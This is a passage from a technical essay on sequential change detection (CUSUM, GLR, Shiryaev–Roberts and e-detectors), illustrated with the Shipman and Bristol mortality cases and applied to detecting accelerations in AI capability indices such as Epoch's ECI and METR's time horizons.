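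To choose γ, let F be the harm from a false alarm, measured in observations of delay as in Shiryaev's cost formulation, and let D be the average number of observations between real changes. The average cost per observation is then roughly

F/γ + (average delay)/D.

Since the delay is roughly log γ / I plus a constant, raising γ by one observation adds about 1/(Iγ) to it. At the minimum, this added cost of delay, divided by D, equals the saving in false alarms, which is F/γ². Solving for γ gives

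γ ≈ F × D × I.

For quarterly data with a real change every five years, D is 20 quarters. If a false alarm does as much harm as a year's delay, F is 4, and for a one-sigma change I is 0.5. The formula then gives γ = 40 quarters, or an average of ten years between false alarms. With Siegmund's approximation for the delay, the γ that minimizes total harm is about 47.

| γ (quarters) | Chance of a false alarm within three years | Average delay (quarters) | Alarms that follow a real change | Cost per year (quarters of delay) |
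|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 45% | 3.4 | 50% | 1.47 |
| 40 | 26% | 4.5 | 67% | 1.29 |
| 100 | 11% | 6.1 | 83% | 1.37 |
| 234 | 5% | 7.6 | 92% | 1.60 |

The loss changes slowly near its minimum. Choosing γ = 100 instead of 47 raises it by only 7%, so a rough estimate of F is good enough. But the 5% limit on false alarms in three years, which sounds like an ordinary scientific standard, raises the loss about 24% above the minimum. That limit would be the right choice if a false alarm did much more harm than a year's delay.

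### The Bristol and Shipman data

Delay did much more harm in two British medical scandals. Harold Shipman, a family doctor arrested in 1998, murdered at least 215 patients. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary, too many children died after heart surgery. In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003) applied a version of Wald's test to the records to find out when it could have raised an alarm. "Risk-adjusted" means that the expected number of deaths allows for differences between patients.

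Suppose E deaths are expected and O occur. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the log likelihood ratio for a doubling of mortality is

O × log 2 − E.

Each death adds 0.69 to the total, and each expected death subtracts 1. With Wald's error probabilities α and β both set to 1%, the upper boundary is 4.6. It rises to 9.2 if both are set to one in ten thousand, and to 13.8 if both are set to one in a million. The total for Shipman's female patients aged 65 and over passed the highest of these boundaries in 1985.

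If mortality doubles, the total rises by about 0.39 for each expected death, so it takes about 12 excess deaths to reach the lowest boundary and 36 to reach the highest. A stricter boundary is still attractive to a health service that monitors many doctors. Spiegelhalter and Best (2004), in *Shipman's statistical legacy*, put the number of family doctors in England and Wales at 27,000 or more. Wald's α limits the chance that a doctor with normal mortality ever crosses the boundary, so there could be about 270 false alarms at an α of 1%, but probably none at one in a million.

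That calculation assumes that the model of normal mortality is correct. In a pilot study of 1,009 doctors, death rates varied more than 30-fold even after adjustment for patients' ages. Between 1993 and 1999, 12 of the doctors, including Shipman, crossed a CUSUM threshold of 3. Deaths in care homes probably explained the other 11. *Following Shipman* (2003), the report of the study, also tried a threshold with an estimated 97% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate, and 33 doctors crossed it.

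The date of the alarm also depends on the records and the comparison group. Spiegelhalter and colleagues found that the test could have flagged Shipman as early as 1985 or as late as 1997. Spiegelhalter and Best call him only "theoretically" detectable at the end of 1985, 13 years before his arrest, because nobody had mortality rates for individual doctors at the time. According to an estimate in a witness statement to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a later inquiry into baby deaths at an English hospital, the CUSUM chart from the pilot study would have flagged him about 18 months before anyone raised concerns. That chart began in 1993, after many of his victims had died.

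Spiegelhalter and colleagues found that the test could have raised an alarm at Bristol after the 1991 Cardiac Surgical Register was published, because it supplied national death rates for comparison. Spiegelhalter's *An initial synthesis of statistical sources* (1999) dates the excess deaths in open-heart operations from 1988 to March 1995. An alarm in 1991 would have come about three years after the excess deaths began and almost four years before they ended.

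Spiegelhalter and Best recommend using CUSUM alarms as a screening tool, with a cautious investigation before anyone accuses a doctor. Investigating first reduces the harm from a false alarm, which justifies a lower threshold. English hospitals have had such a system since 2007. According to *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, the system applies CUSUM charts to 122 diagnoses and procedures every month, and its alerts were critical in triggering the first investigation into Stafford Hospital, which found severe failings in emergency care.

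## Monitoring when the old and new rates are unknown

Spiegelhalter and his colleagues tested for a doubling of a known death rate, and Lorden and Moustakides also assumed that the distributions before and after the change are known. Someone monitoring a new index usually has to estimate the old rate of progress from a few results and can only guess the new rate.

### An unknown size of change

CUSUM requires a guess at the size of the change, δ, but a moderately wrong guess adds little delay. The **generalised likelihood ratio** (GLR) test estimates δ from the data instead.

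Suppose the readings have a known baseline of 0 and a variance of 1, and the last r of them average x̄. The log likelihood ratio for a change just before those readings is r(δx̄ − δ²/2). It is largest when δ = x̄, where it equals

r x̄² / 2.

The GLR test calculates this value for every possible r and raises an alarm when the largest reaches a threshold. To detect only rises, it ignores negative averages. In the nine-reading example, the last five readings average 1.34, which gives 5 × 1.34²/2, or 4.5, compared with 4.2 from the CUSUM test with δ = 1.

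A GLR statistic of 4.5 is weaker evidence of a change than a CUSUM statistic of 4.2, because the GLR test searches over possible sizes of the change as well as possible dates, so noise alone is more likely to produce a high value. Siegmund and Venkatraman's 1995 approximation gives a GLR threshold of about 5.1 for an average run length of 335 observations, compared with 4 for CUSUM, so the GLR test would not have raised an alarm at the ninth reading.

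The extra delay is modest. After a real change, using the fitted δ instead of the true one raises the log likelihood ratio by half a unit on average, which offsets about half of the increase in the threshold. If the change is one standard deviation, the ratio takes just over one more reading to gain the remaining 0.6 units.

A **mixture** test averages the likelihood ratio over many sizes instead of choosing the best one. If the weights follow a standard normal curve and the last r readings add up to s, the averaged ratio is

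exp[s² / (2(r + 1))] / √(r + 1).

At r readings after a one-sigma change, the log of the mixture likelihood ratio averages r/2 − ½ log(r + 1), while the log ratio for the correct δ averages r/2. The mixture therefore needs about 12.6 readings to collect the evidence that 10 readings provide when δ is known. The logarithmic term grows so slowly that it becomes negligible for very long run lengths, and Xie and colleagues report that a mixture test is first-order optimal with practically any weights.

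If the monitor adds up the mixtures for all starting dates, the run-length guarantee of the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure still holds, because a weighted average of likelihood ratios, like a single ratio, has an expected value of 1 before a change. The GLR test has no such guarantee because it uses the largest of several ratios, which has an expected value above 1.

Both tests generally have to keep all the past readings, which is a problem when data arrive every second. A window-limited GLR test considers only changes that began within the last w readings. Wang and Xie explain that the test remains first-order optimal if w is at least log γ / I, where I is the information per observation for the smallest change of interest. For γ = 40 and a change of half a standard deviation, w has to be about 30. With a window of eight readings, the evidence for such a change would average only 1.5, however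 long the change lasted. At four readings a year, any computer can check every possible starting date, so there is no reason to use a window.

### The error in an extrapolated trend

A wrong baseline does more damage than a wrong δ, because it changes the false-alarm rate as well as the delay.

Suppose an analyst fits a straight line by least squares to scores at times 1 to n, and the scores scatter independently around the true line with standard deviation σ. The height of the fitted line at the middle of the data has an error variance of σ²/n. The slope has an error variance of σ² divided by the sum of the squared distances from the middle, which is n(n² − 1)/12. The two errors are uncorrelated. A point h steps after the last score is h + (n − 1)/2 steps from the middle, so the variance of the error in the extrapolated line is

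σ² × {1/n + 12[h + (n − 1)/2]² / [n(n² − 1)]}.

The table gives its square root, in units of σ.

| Scores used for the fit | 1 step ahead | 4 steps ahead | 8 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.22 | 2.51 | 4.28 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 1.21 | 1.81 |
| 12 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 1.17 |
| 20 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.71 |

As more new scores arrive, their noise averages out, but the error in the line remains because the analyst compares every new score with the same line.

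For example, suppose the slope fitted to eight quarterly scores is one standard error too low, or 0.154σ per quarter, and the analyst runs a CUSUM test with a reference value of 0.5 and a threshold of 4. Even if every later score falls on the true line, the first is 0.69σ above the fitted line and the seventh is 1.62σ above it. The CUSUM passes 4 at the seventh score, so the analyst would announce a false acceleration in less than two years, using a test with a nominal average run length of 84 years. If the slope were too high by the same amount, the scores would fall further and further below the fitted line, and a real acceleration would have to make up that shortfall before the test could detect it.

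In the quarterly index example, the gains between records are independent, with a standard deviation of 2 points, so the analyst estimates the trend from the average gain. With eight earlier gains, the standard error is 2/√8, or 0.71 points a quarter, which is 2.8 points a year. An error in the trend shifts every later standardised gain by the same amount. The next table uses Siegmund's approximation to show the effect on a CUSUM test for a one-sigma change with a threshold of 2, when the true rate rises from 14 to 22 points a year. The rows cover trend estimates from two standard errors too low to two too high.

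| Estimated old rate (points a year) | Average run length (quarters) | Average delay (quarters) |
|---|---|---|
| 8.3 | 7 | 2.3 |
| 11.2 | 14 | 3.0 |
| 14.0 | 39 | 4.4 |
| 16.8 | 149 | 7.5 |
| 19.7 | 713 | 16 |

The analyst sees only the estimate, so they don't know which row applies. Halving the standard error would take 32 earlier gains, or eight years of data.

### Changes that come too early

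One way to remove the baseline from the problem is to use only the differences between readings, which are the same whatever the baseline is. Gordon and Pollak (1997), in *Average Run Length to False Alarm for Surveillance Schemes*, analyse Shiryaev–Roberts procedures of this kind. Suppose m readings come before a possible change and r after it, and let D be the average of the later readings minus the average of the earlier ones. For normal readings with a variance of 1, their log likelihood ratio can be written as

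[mr / (m + r)] × (δD − δ²/2).

With a known baseline, the first factor would be r, and D would be the average of the later readings.

Gordon and Pollak prove that, for high thresholds, this procedure has practically the same average run length as one designed for a known baseline. They also describe a version that uses the ranks of the readings and doesn't require the readings to be normally distributed. So not knowing the baseline needn't cause more false alarms, but it does make real changes harder to detect.

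After a one-sigma change, the log likelihood ratio averages half of mr/(m + r), where m is the number of baseline readings and r is the number of new readings. This average can never exceed m/2, however many new readings arrive. With eight baseline readings, it is 2.0 after eight new readings and approaches 4.0 as more arrive. It takes 95 new readings, or almost 24 years of quarterly data, to reach 3.7, the logarithm of 40. Individual series can differ a lot from these averages because of chance variation in the baseline readings. In about 24% of series, the log likelihood ratio for the true change date eventually settles below 2.

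If the change comes before the first reading, m is zero and the likelihood ratio is always 1, because the readings would look the same whether the rate had always been high or had risen before monitoring began.

This limit does not come from a poor choice of test. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, consider any rule that keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm below α for every possible constant distribution, including the new one. If m readings come before the change, they prove that the probability of ever detecting it is at most

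(m × I₀ + log 2) / log(1/α).

Here I₀ is the divergence of the old distribution from the new one. It equals I for a shift in a normal mean. With α = 1% and a one-sigma change, the probability is at most 37% after two baseline readings and 58% after four. From eight readings on, the formula gives more than 100%, so it no longer limits the probability. A rule with a finite average run length will eventually raise an alarm even after an early change, but that may just be the false alarm it would have raised if the rate had stayed steady.

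### Self-starting charts and regression monitoring

A self-starting chart, which Douglas Hawkins proposed for CUSUM in 1987, updates the baseline during monitoring. The chart compares each reading with the average of all the earlier ones and divides the difference by its standard deviation. When nothing has changed and the readings are normal with a known variance, these standardised differences are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, so the usual CUSUM thresholds apply. (If the variance is unknown, a further transformation allows for estimating it.)

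After a change, the new readings enter the average too, and the chart gradually adopts the new mean as its baseline. If the mean rises by δ after m readings, the jth standardised difference after the change averages

δm / √[(m + j − 1)(m + j)].

For a one-sigma rise after eight baseline readings, this value is 0.94 for the first new reading, 0.64 for the fifth and 0.49 for the ninth. The last is below the reference value of 0.5, so Page's sum tends to fall from then on. Leaving out resets, the sum has by then risen by only 1.5 on average, short of a threshold of 2. An inspector who misses the change in the first two years will probably miss it altogether. With m baseline readings, the average rise peaks at about 0.19m, so m must be 11 for it to reach a threshold of 2 and 21 for it to reach a threshold of 4.

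In the 1996 paper where they warned against repeating one-shot tests, Chu, Stinchcombe and White applied the same idea to regression coefficients, such as the slope of a trend. They assume the coefficients were stable during a historical period. One of their methods re-estimates the coefficients as new data arrive and compares them with the historical estimates. Another divides each one-step forecast error by a standard deviation that allows for uncertainty in the fitted line, then adds up the results. For the line fitted to eight scores, the standard deviation of the next forecast error is 1.27σ, because the error in the line adds to the scatter of the score itself.

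Their alarm boundaries widen over time to keep the probability of ever raising a false alarm at a chosen level, such as 5%. Late changes therefore take longer to detect, as with any rule that limits false alarms over the whole future. The 5% is an approximation for long historical periods, so eight scores are too few to rely on it.

### E-detectors

All these methods assume either a particular shape for the distribution or a long history. An **e-detector** replaces that assumption with a single inequality. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo introduced e-detectors as a generalization of the casino argument for the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure.

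An e-detector is a statistic M that starts at zero, is never negative, and satisfies

E[M at time τ] ≤ E[τ]

for every stopping rule τ and every distribution that the data might have before a change. In casino terms, the gamblers can't on average hold more than they brought in, whenever someone decides to count the money.

Suppose, for example, that each reading x lies between 0 and 1 and, before the change, has an expected value of 0.3 given the earlier readings. A gambler can bet so that each reading multiplies the stake by 1 + λ(x − 0.3). With λ = 1, a reading of 0.8 multiplies the stake by 1.5, and a reading of 0.1 multiplies it by 0.8. The multiplier averages 1 for any distribution with a mean of 0.3, so the method works even if the distribution is unknown. Starting a new gambler at each observation and adding up all the gamblers' stakes gives an e-detector.

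A threshold of A again guarantees an average run length of at least A. Let T be the time of the alarm when nothing has changed. Unless T has an infinite average, the alarm always comes eventually, and M is then at least A, so

A ≤ E[M at time T] ≤ E[T].

A similar argument limits early false alarms. Suppose the monitor stops at the alarm or after m observations, whichever comes first. M is at least A if the alarm has come and at least zero if it hasn't, so its average is at least A × P(T ≤ m). By the definition of an e-detector, the average is also at most m. Therefore

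P(T ≤ m) ≤ m/A.

With A = 40, the probability of a false alarm within 12 quarters is at most 30%. At the first observation it is at most 2.5%, which excludes the coin-toss rule.

The bound above also holds when the data determine the length of the monitoring period, if the period's average length replaces m. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* proves the converse, that any alarm rule satisfying this more general bound is equivalent to an e-detector with a threshold of A, so using e-detectors excludes no such rule. The proof constructs the e-detector by setting M to 0 before the alarm and to A afterwards.

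It does exclude some rules that control only the average run length. One such rule in the same paper has an average run length of 100 observations but a 10% chance of a false alarm at the first observation. If the mean rises by one standard deviation before monitoring begins, this rule detects the rise at the first observation 39% of the time. No e-detector with a threshold of 100 can do so more than 9% of the time. But the rule's worst average delay is 11.5 observations, compared with 10.8 for a simple Shewhart chart with the same average run length (both counting the observation that sets off the alarm).

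These guarantees can be stated in observations instead of calendar time, even if earlier results influence when the next observation arrives. If an index goes from four new records a year to eight, an average run length of 40 records lasts five years instead of ten.

### When neither distribution is known

Saha and Ramdas construct an e-detector for cases where both the old and new distributions are unknown. For each distribution that could have produced the whole series without a change, they add up the evidence against it over all starting dates. They then take the smallest of these sums, so the alarm sounds only when no single distribution explains the data well. The false alarm guarantee still holds because the smallest sum can't exceed the sum for the true distribution, which already satisfies the inequality.

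For normal readings with a variance of 1, only the mean is unknown, so we can calculate this statistic for the nine-reading example. The table compares it with the versions that assume more is known. For each version, a threshold of A guarantees an average run length of at least A.

| What the monitor knows | Statistic at the ninth reading |
|---|---|
| Baseline and size of change | 205 |
| Baseline only (mixture over sizes) | 55 |
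| Size of change only | 27 |
| Neither | 4.8 |

With a threshold of 40, only a monitor who knows the baseline would raise an alarm at this reading. For a monitor who knows neither the baseline nor the new rate, the statistic is below 9, which is the most it could average after nine readings if there had been no change. A steady mean of about 1 fits all nine readings well enough, because only four came before the apparent rise.

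The method performs much better with a long baseline. Saha and Ramdas simulated 4,000 series in which the mean rose by one standard deviation after 500 readings, and set A to 1,000. The average delay was 17.3 observations, compared with 28.5 for an earlier method based on confidence intervals. They also compare the delay with log A / I, which is 13.8, but a CUSUM test designed with both distributions known would take only about 10.5 observations with an average run length of 1,000. Their detector may be slower than the CUSUM test partly because it raises fewer false alarms, since 1,000 is only a lower bound on its average run length. A baseline of 500 readings is impractical for a quarterly index because it would take 125 years to collect.

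Leaving the shape of the distribution unspecified can delay detection surprisingly little. In another experiment, Saha and Ramdas measured how quickly bets against a mean of 0.3 grow when readings between 0 and 1 really average 0.5. With a mixture of bets that adapts to the data, one dollar took a median of 153 readings to reach $100,000 when each reading was either 0 or 1, but only 28 when the readings clustered around 0.5. They used the same mixture in both cases, so the method took advantage of the smaller scatter without anyone having to specify it. However, the baseline of 0.3 was known.

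### Which changes can be detected at all

More data can't help if the old and new distributions are impossible to tell apart. In *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models*, Ramdas (2026) determines exactly when this happens for independent observations, given a set of possible old distributions and a set of possible new ones. A change counts as detectable if the worst average delay grows no faster than a multiple of log γ, while the average run length is at least γ and the probability of a false alarm within m observations is at most m/γ.

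One procedure can detect every new distribution in the set if and only if there is a countable list of events, each concerning a fixed number of observations, such that every new distribution makes at least one event on the list more probable than any old distribution could.

Suppose the readings are normal with an unknown mean, and their standard deviation rises from 1 to 2. The probability that two successive readings differ by more than 3 is about 3% before the change and 29% after it, whatever the means are. This event alone makes the change detectable without a known baseline. But if the standard deviation stays at 1 and the mean could be anything both before and after the change, no event can reveal the change in this way, because every new distribution is also a possible old one. Saha and Ramdas can detect such changes only because they consider changes that come after a long enough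 baseline, instead of requiring a short delay for every change point.

A partly known baseline lies between these cases. When a stronger version of the condition holds, Ramdas shows that one e-detector achieves a worst delay of about log γ / Γ for every new distribution. Γ is the fastest rate at which evidence can accumulate against all the old distributions together. If the old mean is somewhere between −0.35 and 0.35 and the new mean is 1, Γ is the information for distinguishing a mean of 1 from a mean of 0.35, or 0.65²/2 = 0.21. If the old mean were known to be 0, Γ would be 0.5, so for large γ the uncertainty makes the delay more than twice as long.

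The limit on early false alarms is essential to the theorem. Ramdas gives an example in which Γ is zero, so evidence for the change can't accumulate at any steady rate. Yet in this example a rule can still have a worst delay of at most two observations and an average run length between γ and γ + 2 under every old distribution. This is an extreme form of the problem that Mei raised.

### Dependent observations

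The e-detector proofs do not assume that observations are independent. But they do require each bet to be fair given everything observed so far, and dependence can make a bet unfair.

Suppose successive standard normal readings have a correlation of 0.5 and the last one was 1.5. Without a change, the next reading has a mean of 0.75 and a variance of 0.75. A likelihood ratio computed as if the readings were independent, with δ = 1, then has an expected value of 1.87 instead of 1. A gambler can profit by betting after high readings, so the threshold no longer guarantees the average run length. Positive correlation shortens CUSUM's average run length for the same reason.

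The remedy is to build the dependence into the bets. Saha and Ramdas do this for a series of zeros and ones in which the chance of a one depends on the previous value. Both probabilities are unknown, but their detector keeps the m/A bound and the guaranteed run length because it tests the readings against every possible pair of probabilities. For a large threshold and a late enough change, the delay is again at most about log A / I, where I is now the information per transition, as in Lai's bound for dependent data.

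The bets on readings between 0 and 1 remain fair even if the scatter changes over time or depends on earlier readings, as long as the expected value of the next reading stays at the baseline value. But if a run of high readings makes the next one likely to be high too, the monitor has to model that tendency, and a short baseline period provides little data for estimating it.

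## How long detection takes with a few AI results a year

For AI progress, an average detection delay of four or five observations can be more than a year, and each observation is imprecise. People most often judge the speed of progress using two series, Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI) and the time horizon measured by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

### Records on the Epoch Capabilities Index

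The ECI relies on item-response theory, the statistical method behind many standardised exams. Epoch estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and an ability for each model, choosing the values that best fit all the available scores. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that combining many benchmarks in this way makes the result harder to interpret than a measure tied to something outside the tests. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, to 130 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, to 150.

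Epoch AI lists thirteen records between September 2024 and June 2026, or about seven a year, at intervals of 16 to 104 days. Some give little information about the rate of progress. For example, GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points, and o3-pro beat o3 by 0.5. Before September 2024, almost a year passed between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the next record, Claude 3 Opus. Most of the calculations below assume four informative results a year, which is a cautious estimate for the present.

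Counting only record scores also discards evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 both scored about two points below Epoch's trend line, and neither beat the record set in June. That is mild evidence against an acceleration, but a monitor who counts only records would miss it. Logging the best score at the end of each quarter would avoid the problem.

The 90% intervals for the 2026 records extend about 3 points either way, which corresponds to a standard deviation σ of about 2. The records scatter less than that around Epoch's trend line, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, partly because Epoch fitted the line to these same records. Another likely reason is that neighbouring models share some of their errors. If Epoch overestimates the difficulty of a benchmark, every model that does well on it gets too high a score, and the gains between them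 hardly change.

Past scores can also change. Epoch AI's earlier analysis of the April 2024 acceleration listed Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with a score of 132.3 and a date of May 2024, which made it a record by four points. The newer table lists two versions of the model, one from May with a score of 127.2 and one from September with 132.7. The May version is therefore no longer a record, and a monitor's running total from 2024 would have to change.

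### METR's time horizon

METR measures a model by the length of the software tasks it can do. As Nguyen and Fithian describe the method, several software engineers attempt each of 228 tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks there are too few valid attempts, so an expert's figure takes their place. The model then tries every task repeatedly. If p is its chance of success on a task that takes a human t minutes, METR fits the curve

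log [p/(1 − p)] = α − β log₂ t.

The time horizon is the value of t at which p is 50%, which is 2^(α/β) minutes. Progress on this measure has been roughly exponential, so a natural quantity to monitor is log₂ of the horizon, which counts doublings.

In the METR results that Epoch reproduces, four models set a new record in 2024 and seven in 2025. METR doesn't test every model, and it warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that limited capacity may cause it to publish late or skip a release. The time between a model's release and METR's result adds to the detection delay, and no stopping rule can remove it.

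METR's estimates have wide error bars. Its first estimate for GPT-5 was 137 minutes, with an interval from 67 to 271, a factor of two in each direction. If that is a 95% interval, the standard deviation is about half a doubling. The intervals become much wider when a model can do nearly all the tasks, because few tasks are left to put an upper limit on its ability. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR's estimate was about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that there are few tasks of the longest lengths, and that the time humans take on them is more often guessed than measured.

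This made the large increase measured for Opus 4.6 hard to interpret. Its horizon was about 1.3 doublings longer than that of Opus 4.5, which was released two and a half months earlier and had a horizon of about 5 hours. At the previous rate of a little less than two doublings a year, the expected increase was about 0.35 doublings. But the interval for Opus 4.6 implies a standard deviation of about 0.9 doublings, so the excess is about one standard deviation, even if we ignore the error in the score for Opus 4.5. If the rate had not changed, an excess at least that large would occur about one time in six. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, likewise concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artifact.

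In January 2026, METR (2026) also introduced a larger set of tasks and used it to re-estimate 14 of the 33 models it had measured. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lower scores for old models and higher scores for new ones make the trend steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days without any new model. The rise for GPT-5 alone is 0.63 doublings, more than one standard deviation. An analyst who compared its new score with a baseline from the old tasks could have mistaken the change of test for faster progress. Recalculating the entire series with one set of tasks would avoid this error, but METR could not retest some old models because they were no longer available.

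A large error in the time horizons can matter less for detecting a change in trend than its size suggests. If it multiplies every horizon by the same factor, it moves the whole trend line up or down without changing the slope. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one bias that would affect the slope. METR may have recruited stronger engineers for the harder tasks, and their faster times would make those tasks look too short, so measured progress would slow down as models reached them.

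Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem with the scale when they compared the tasks' estimated difficulty for AI models with the human times. Difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. If AI ability improved at a constant rate, the time horizon would therefore grow faster in this range and then slow down again. The record time horizon in Epoch's copy of the data rose from 9 minutes in November 2023 to 39 minutes in December 2024, which covers much of the flat range. A CUSUM test on the number of doublings could have raised an alarm during that period because of the scale alone.

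### From observations to years

Suppose the monitor accepts one false alarm every ten years on average. With two, four or twelve results a year, the average run length γ must be 20, 40 or 120 results. For a CUSUM test that watches for a rise of one standard deviation, Siegmund's approximation then gives these delays:

| Results a year | γ (results) | Average delay (results) | Average delay (years) |
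|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 40 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 12 | 120 | 6.4 | 0.5 |

Monthly results reduce the detection delay from twenty months to about six, even though an alarm requires more observations because there are more chances for a false alarm over ten years.

This comparison is too favorable to frequent testing because it assumes that the change raises every result by one standard deviation, however often results arrive. That assumption fits a machine that goes out of adjustment, since every item it makes afterwards is too large by the same amount. But when the *rate* of progress rises, the first result after the change is barely above the old trend, and the difference builds up with time. An extra 8 points a year adds 4 points in six months but only 0.7 points in one month.

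### The delay for a change of slope

Let Δ be the increase in the rate, in points a year, and m the number of results a year. If the change happens at time zero, the jth result afterwards comes at time j/m, when the index is on average Δj/m above the old trend. Suppose each score also has an independent measurement error with standard deviation σ. In standard deviations, the average excess of the jth result is then

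δⱼ = Δj/(mσ).

Its log likelihood ratio averages δⱼ²/2, as for any shift in a normal mean. The sum of the squares from 1 to n is about n³/3, so after n results the evidence averages about

Δ²n³/(6m²σ²).

After t years, n is mt, and the evidence is Δ²mt³/(6σ²). Setting this equal to a threshold b on the log likelihood ratio gives the approximate delay in years:

t ≈ [6σ²b/(mΔ²)]^(1/3).

The evidence grows with the cube of the time since the change, because results keep arriving and each is further from the old trend than the last. A result one year after the change carries sixteen times as much evidence as one three months after it. Because of this cubic growth, doubling the number of results a year cuts the detection delay by only 21%, and halving the delay takes eight times as many results a year.

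For the ECI, let σ = 2 and m = 4. The casino argument for the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure works here too because, when nothing has changed, a bet on a change of slope is as fair as a bet on a shift. A threshold of b = log 40, or about 3.7, therefore guarantees an average run length of at least 40 results, or ten years.

If the rate rises from 8 to 15 points a year, as in Epoch's analysis of 2024, Δ is 7 and the delay is 0.77 years, or about nine months. An exact sum over the quarterly results gives the same answer. The evidence averages 0.4 after one quarter, 1.9 after two and 5.4 after three, so it passes the threshold of 3.7 at the third result.

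If the rate then doubled from 15 to 30 points a year, the delay would be five to six months. By that time the index would have gained about 14 points, almost a year's progress at the old rate. It would be 6.9 points above the old trend, compared with 5.4 points when the alarm comes for the smaller acceleration. So a larger acceleration takes less time to detect, but the index is further above the old trend when the alarm comes.

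The same formula gives an estimate of how much METR's test ceiling delays detection. Suppose the horizon's doubling time falls from seven months to four, which adds about 1.3 doublings a year. With four results a year and a standard deviation of half a doubling, detection takes about 11 months. If the standard deviation is instead 0.9 doublings, as the interval for Opus 4.6 implies, detection takes about 17 months.

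All these figures assume that the old trend is known. Estimating it from only a few results can make the delay much longer or cause a false alarm. On the other hand, the threshold b = 3.7 is cautious because it guarantees at least the target run length, so a lower threshold might meet the target with a shorter delay.

### When progress itself is irregular

Uneven progress adds to the scatter from measurement error. A laboratory may find a better training method earlier than the trend predicts, and later models will keep the advantage, so the deviation doesn't average out in the next test. In the simplest model, the index follows a random walk around its trend, and the accumulated deviations have a variance of s²t after t years.

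After a change, the extra progress over t years averages Δt. The evidence is the square of this divided by twice the variance:

(Δt)²/(2s²t) = Δ²t/(2s²).

The statistic reaches the threshold b after about 2s²b/Δ² years, regardless of the number of results a year. If the random walk is the only uncertainty, the latest score contains all the information in the intermediate scores about the average rate since the change, so testing more often only gives a chance to notice the change slightly sooner.

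If the scatter in Epoch's thirteen records came entirely from a random walk, s² would be about 16, or a standard deviation of 4 points over a year. For a rise from 8 to 15 points a year, the formula then gives a delay of 2.4 years with b = 3.7. This overestimates the delay, for the same reason that log γ / I does. Siegmund's approximation gives 1.3 years at every testing frequency. The next table compares the two kinds of scatter for this acceleration, with one false alarm in ten years.

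| Results a year | Delay with measurement error, σ = 2 (months) | Delay with a random walk, s² = 16 (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 16 |
| 4 | 9 | 16 |
| 12 | 7 | 16 |
| 52 | 5 | 16 |

Epoch's records favour measurement error over a random walk, and so favour the column with the shorter delays. The expected correlation between successive gains is about −0.5 if measurement errors are independent and about zero in a random walk. In the records, it is −0.56 after subtracting the trend, with a standard error of nearly 0.3 because there are only twelve gains. This correlation is weaker evidence about slow deviations, which might take several years to show up, and 21 months of steady growth provide no information about those.

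### CUSUM on the records of 2024

We can test these estimates by running CUSUM on Epoch's newer scores against the old rate of 8 points a year. The trend line starts from GPT-4 Turbo's score of 127.6 on 9 April 2024, one day after the acceleration date in Epoch's earlier analysis. x is the score's distance above this line divided by σ, which we set to 2. The reference value is 0.5 and the threshold is 2.

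| Record | Date in 2024 | ECI | Old trend | x | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May | 128.8 | 128.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June | 130.0 | 129.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| o1-mini | 12 September | 136.6 | 131.0 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| o1 | 17 December | 142.7 | 133.1 | 4.8 | 6.6 |

The alarm comes on 12 September, five months after Epoch's date for the change. That day OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview, its first **reasoning models**, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch counts only o1-mini as a record, because o1-preview scored slightly lower, at 135.8. An analyst might reasonably have used o1-preview instead, since METR's results include it and not o1-mini. With o1-preview, the sum would have reached only 1.9 in September, and the alarm would have come with o1 in December, eight months after the change. Counting both models raises the September sum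 to 4.2, but this treats one company's new method as two independent pieces of evidence.

Detection in either September or December would be slightly faster than the nine months from the formula. The agreement is partly luck, because the index did not climb gradually away from the old trend. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was less than a point above the trend in June, and o1-mini was 5.6 points above it twelve weeks later. Even a line that rose by 15 points a year from April would have reached only 134.0 by then. The September alarm was therefore good evidence that the old trend no longer fitted, but only later results could distinguish a faster rate from a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. By December the gap had grown to 9.5 points, which a single jump in September doesn't explain.

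The exercise also depends heavily on hindsight. Nobody could have run this test in 2024, because the method behind the ECI dates from 2025. The scores come from a version of the index that Epoch calculated with data up to September 2026, so they use benchmark results that didn't exist when the models came out. The old rate of 8 points a year is the slope before a break that Epoch found using later data. The rate's 90% interval runs from 6 to 11, and at 11 points a year, o1-mini would bring the sum to only 1.7 and the alarm would again come in December.

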